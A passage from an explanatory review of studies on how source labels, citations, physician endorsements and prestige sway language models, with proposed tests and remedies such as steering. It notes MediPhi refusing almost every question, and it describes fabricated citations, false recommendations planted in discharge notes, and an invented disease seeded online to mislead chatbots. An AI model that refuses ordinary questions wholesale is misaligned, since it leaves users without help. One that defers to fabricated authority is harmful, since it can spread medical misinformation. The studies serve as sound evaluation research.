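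Education labels were a partial exception. On factual questions, they appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's explanations and 58% of those from Google's Gemma 3 27B. On stories, the labels moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points but appeared in only 13% of its explanations, so a developer who relied on those explanations would have worried about factual questions instead of stories.

Asking a model which sources it considers credible isn't a reliable test either. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models about 15 pairs of source types, and in 38 of the 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when choosing between tables. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and observed preferences often differed. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly but accounts with more followers when choosing between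 articles. Swapping the labels and comparing the answers avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself.

### Citations that made models doubt true claims

An assistant often encounters authority as a citation. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built the AuthorityBench benchmark to test how citations affect answers. Its 220,564 prompts cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and pair both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. The researchers tested seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini, and used another model to judge whether each answer contained a factual error.

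Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32% to 47%. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors for the Claude, GPT and Llama models, increased them slightly for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no clear difference for DeepSeek V3.2. Greater trust alone doesn't explain these results, because it should have reduced errors on true claims and increased them on false ones.

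The Claude, GPT and Llama models became more likely to reject a claim, true or false, when it came with a fabricated citation, which looks more like suspicion than deference. If someone attributes a true statement about history to a paper that doesn't exist, the model should doubt the citation but still accept the statement. Khurana and colleagues similarly suggest that the citation works as a credibility check in some families of models and as an endorsement in others.

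Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. However, half the citations came from a different field than the claim, and all the real citations for general-knowledge claims were to papers on other subjects. A model that objected to an irrelevant citation may sometimes have seemed to deny the claim, so the size of the effect is uncertain. These results therefore don't show that citing the right paper makes an assistant less accurate.

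Prestige made almost no difference. The researchers sorted journals and other outlets into four tiers, and each model's error rates for the four tiers differed by less than 4 points, in no consistent order. A fabricated paper in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal.

### False claims in hospital notes

For *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on false medical claims. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

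The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that they accepted 46% of those in hospital notes but only 9% of those from Reddit. The hospital's authority may not explain the whole 37-point gap, because the claims also differed. Many Reddit myths are well known, and models were probably trained on articles debunking them, whereas there may be no articles about a small change to one patient's instructions.

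Omar and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison. They kept the claim fixed and added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it, which raised acceptance by only about 3 points. The hospital setting may still explain part of the much larger gap, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the claims' difficulty. Testing the same false recommendation in both a discharge note and a Reddit post could separate them.

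GPT-4o accepted about 11% of the false claims, while a small Gemma model accepted more than 60%. Models trained specially for medicine generally did worse than general ones, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims because it refused to answer almost everything. A test therefore needs true claims as well, because without them a model that doubts every doctor would rank above one that can tell good advice from bad.

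### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested chatbots on bixonimania, a disease she had made up that supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that nobody has peer-reviewed) about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining that blue light caused it.

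Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had invented a university for the papers' lead author because universities rank highly as sources of information. She also left clues that the work was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that all of it was made up. When she described the symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and named the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Other researchers later cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal, which gave the disease a genuine credential.

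The case is a good warning, but it can't show how much the invented university mattered. The team published blog posts as well as preprints, and no other source on the web contradicted them about bixonimania. The chatbots might have repeated the claims even without the preprints. In a controlled test, researchers could give a model the same text about two invented diseases, attribute one to a university and the other to an anonymous blog, and see which it treated as more credible. They could paste the documents into the conversation to avoid putting more false medical information on the web.

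The clues are more informative about argument quality. Anyone who read the paper would have found its admission that it was invented, and that should have outweighed any university affiliation. Like the imaginary assistant that barely used the rerun, the chatbots seem to have made little use of decisive evidence. An assistant that opened the paper before citing it would probably have avoided the mistake, however much it trusted universities.

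### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments differ in what the researchers varied and in what they could know about the right answer.

| Study | What changed | Did argument quality vary? | Was the truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Facts Win?* | Source of a bare fact | No argument | No |
| Mammen and colleagues | Rank of the person endorsing an answer | No argument | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, news test | Outlet named on an article | Yes, but nobody scored it | No |
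| Marioriyad and colleagues | Label on an answer or story | Yes, but not in a controlled way | No |
| Howell and colleagues | Author's name and university | No, all papers were strong | No |
| Khurana and colleagues | Citation attached to a claim | No argument | Yes |
| Omar and colleagues | Setting and framing of a claim | Only the added framing | Yes, all false |

None of these experiments both systematically varied whether arguments were sound or flawed and used conclusions known to be true or false. In the experiments that gave no argument, following the better source may have been the most accurate policy available, so their results can't distinguish authority bias from reasonable trust. Schuster and colleagues, to their credit, don't claim to know which preferences a model should have.

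The findings on prestige partly reflect how the researchers asked. Suppose a model assigns a 51% chance that, of two otherwise identical papers, the one from the more famous journal is better. If it has to choose and always picks the more likely option, it will choose that paper every time. If it rates each paper separately, the same slight preference may change its rating by a point or less. So Khan and colleagues could find strong preferences between journals while Khurana and colleagues found that a journal's prestige hardly affected whether models accepted a claim.

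Endorsements made models accept more claims in two of the studies, whereas fabricated citations made several models accept fewer. This may be because nobody can check an unnamed physician, but a citation gives an author, a journal and a year, so a model may detect a mismatch between the citation and the claim. Researchers could test this by attributing the same claim first to an unnamed expert and then to a fabricated paper.

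Popularity also had opposite effects in two studies. The models Schuster and colleagues tested were more likely to choose a claim when it was repeated. But when Omar and colleagues added that many people supported a false medical claim, models accepted it almost 20 points less often. Bad health advice often includes phrases like "many people support this", so models may have learned to discount the phrase without learning to ignore repetition.

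Larger models don't reliably do better or worse. Khan and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences between sources, probably because they had learned more about each source's reputation. A larger model has probably also learned more medicine, which would help it reject a false claim whoever made it. In AuthorityBench, size didn't predict which models would resist fabricated citations. Most of the other studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and even AuthorityBench tested mainly small or inexpensive ones. The strongest current models can check many more arguments themselves, so they should need credentials less often, but these experiments don't show whether they rely on credentials less.

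### Remedies and their side effects

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original preference for the government source. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news outlet, which had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

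Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose a seller on Amazon, it picked the cheapest one 48% of the time. When told to put price first, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time. When told to put delivery speed first, it picked the fastest seller more often, but price affected its choices less. Telling an assistant to rerun the code might therefore work better than telling it to ignore the author's name, although nobody has compared the two.

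Schuster and colleagues also retrained a small Gemma model to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. It also shrank the model's preference for a government source over no source from about 30 points to 21. The retrained model also gave less extra weight to separate tables from two different users, which is a problem if the users checked the claim independently.

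Mammen and colleagues changed a model's internal activity instead, a technique called steering. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over correct answers written in an expert's style, subtracted the average for correct answers written in a beginner's style, and used the difference to represent expertise. When the researchers subtracted this difference from the models' internal activity during medical questions, the models recovered much of the accuracy they had lost when physicians endorsed wrong answers.

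They didn't report how steering affected the model's response to correct endorsements. If steering makes a model ignore physicians altogether, it will also remove the benefit of good advice. The DeepSeek model would then score 54% instead of 85% with physicians who are right 90% of the time. A developer could accept that loss if attackers often pretended to be physicians, but not in a hospital that had verified its staff.

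Hiding the author from the model that rates the argument avoids this trade-off, because another copy can use the credential afterwards. But removing the name may not be enough. Before their experiment, Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data had included earlier versions or news coverage. They had to change the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. An assistant can't safely rewrite every argument it assesses, since rewording might remove a flaw or add one. For well-known work, checking the evidence directly is better than relying on blinding.

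### A test with known answers

A developer could run the missing experiment using claims that published analyses contain errors. Suppose it has collected 400 such claims and paid people to rerun the analyses, so it knows which claims are right. A specialist could write a similar claim with a hidden mistake for each right one, and a corrected version of each wrong one. The assistant would then see every argument, original or rewritten, in two separate conversations, attributed to an anonymous blogger in one and to a statistician in the other.

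The developer has to use real records to determine how much credentials should affect the assistant's judgment, because the test makes both authors equally accurate. If statisticians' odds of being right about such errors are 16 times bloggers', the assistant's odds that a claim is right should be about 16 times higher when the same claim carries a statistician's name rather than a blogger's. Rewarding the assistant for accuracy on the test's answers would teach it to ignore credentials, since they carry no information inside the test. Any training set should therefore include real disputes with their real authors.

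The developer should also run the test with and without tools. With the figures assumed earlier, a statistician's lead over a blogger should be about 49 points when the assistant has only read a convincing argument and about 8 points when the argument has passed a rerun. If the lead stays near 49 points after a successful rerun, the assistant is still relying on the name despite having better evidence. If the lead is near 8 points after reading alone, the assistant is probably too confident in its own judgment.
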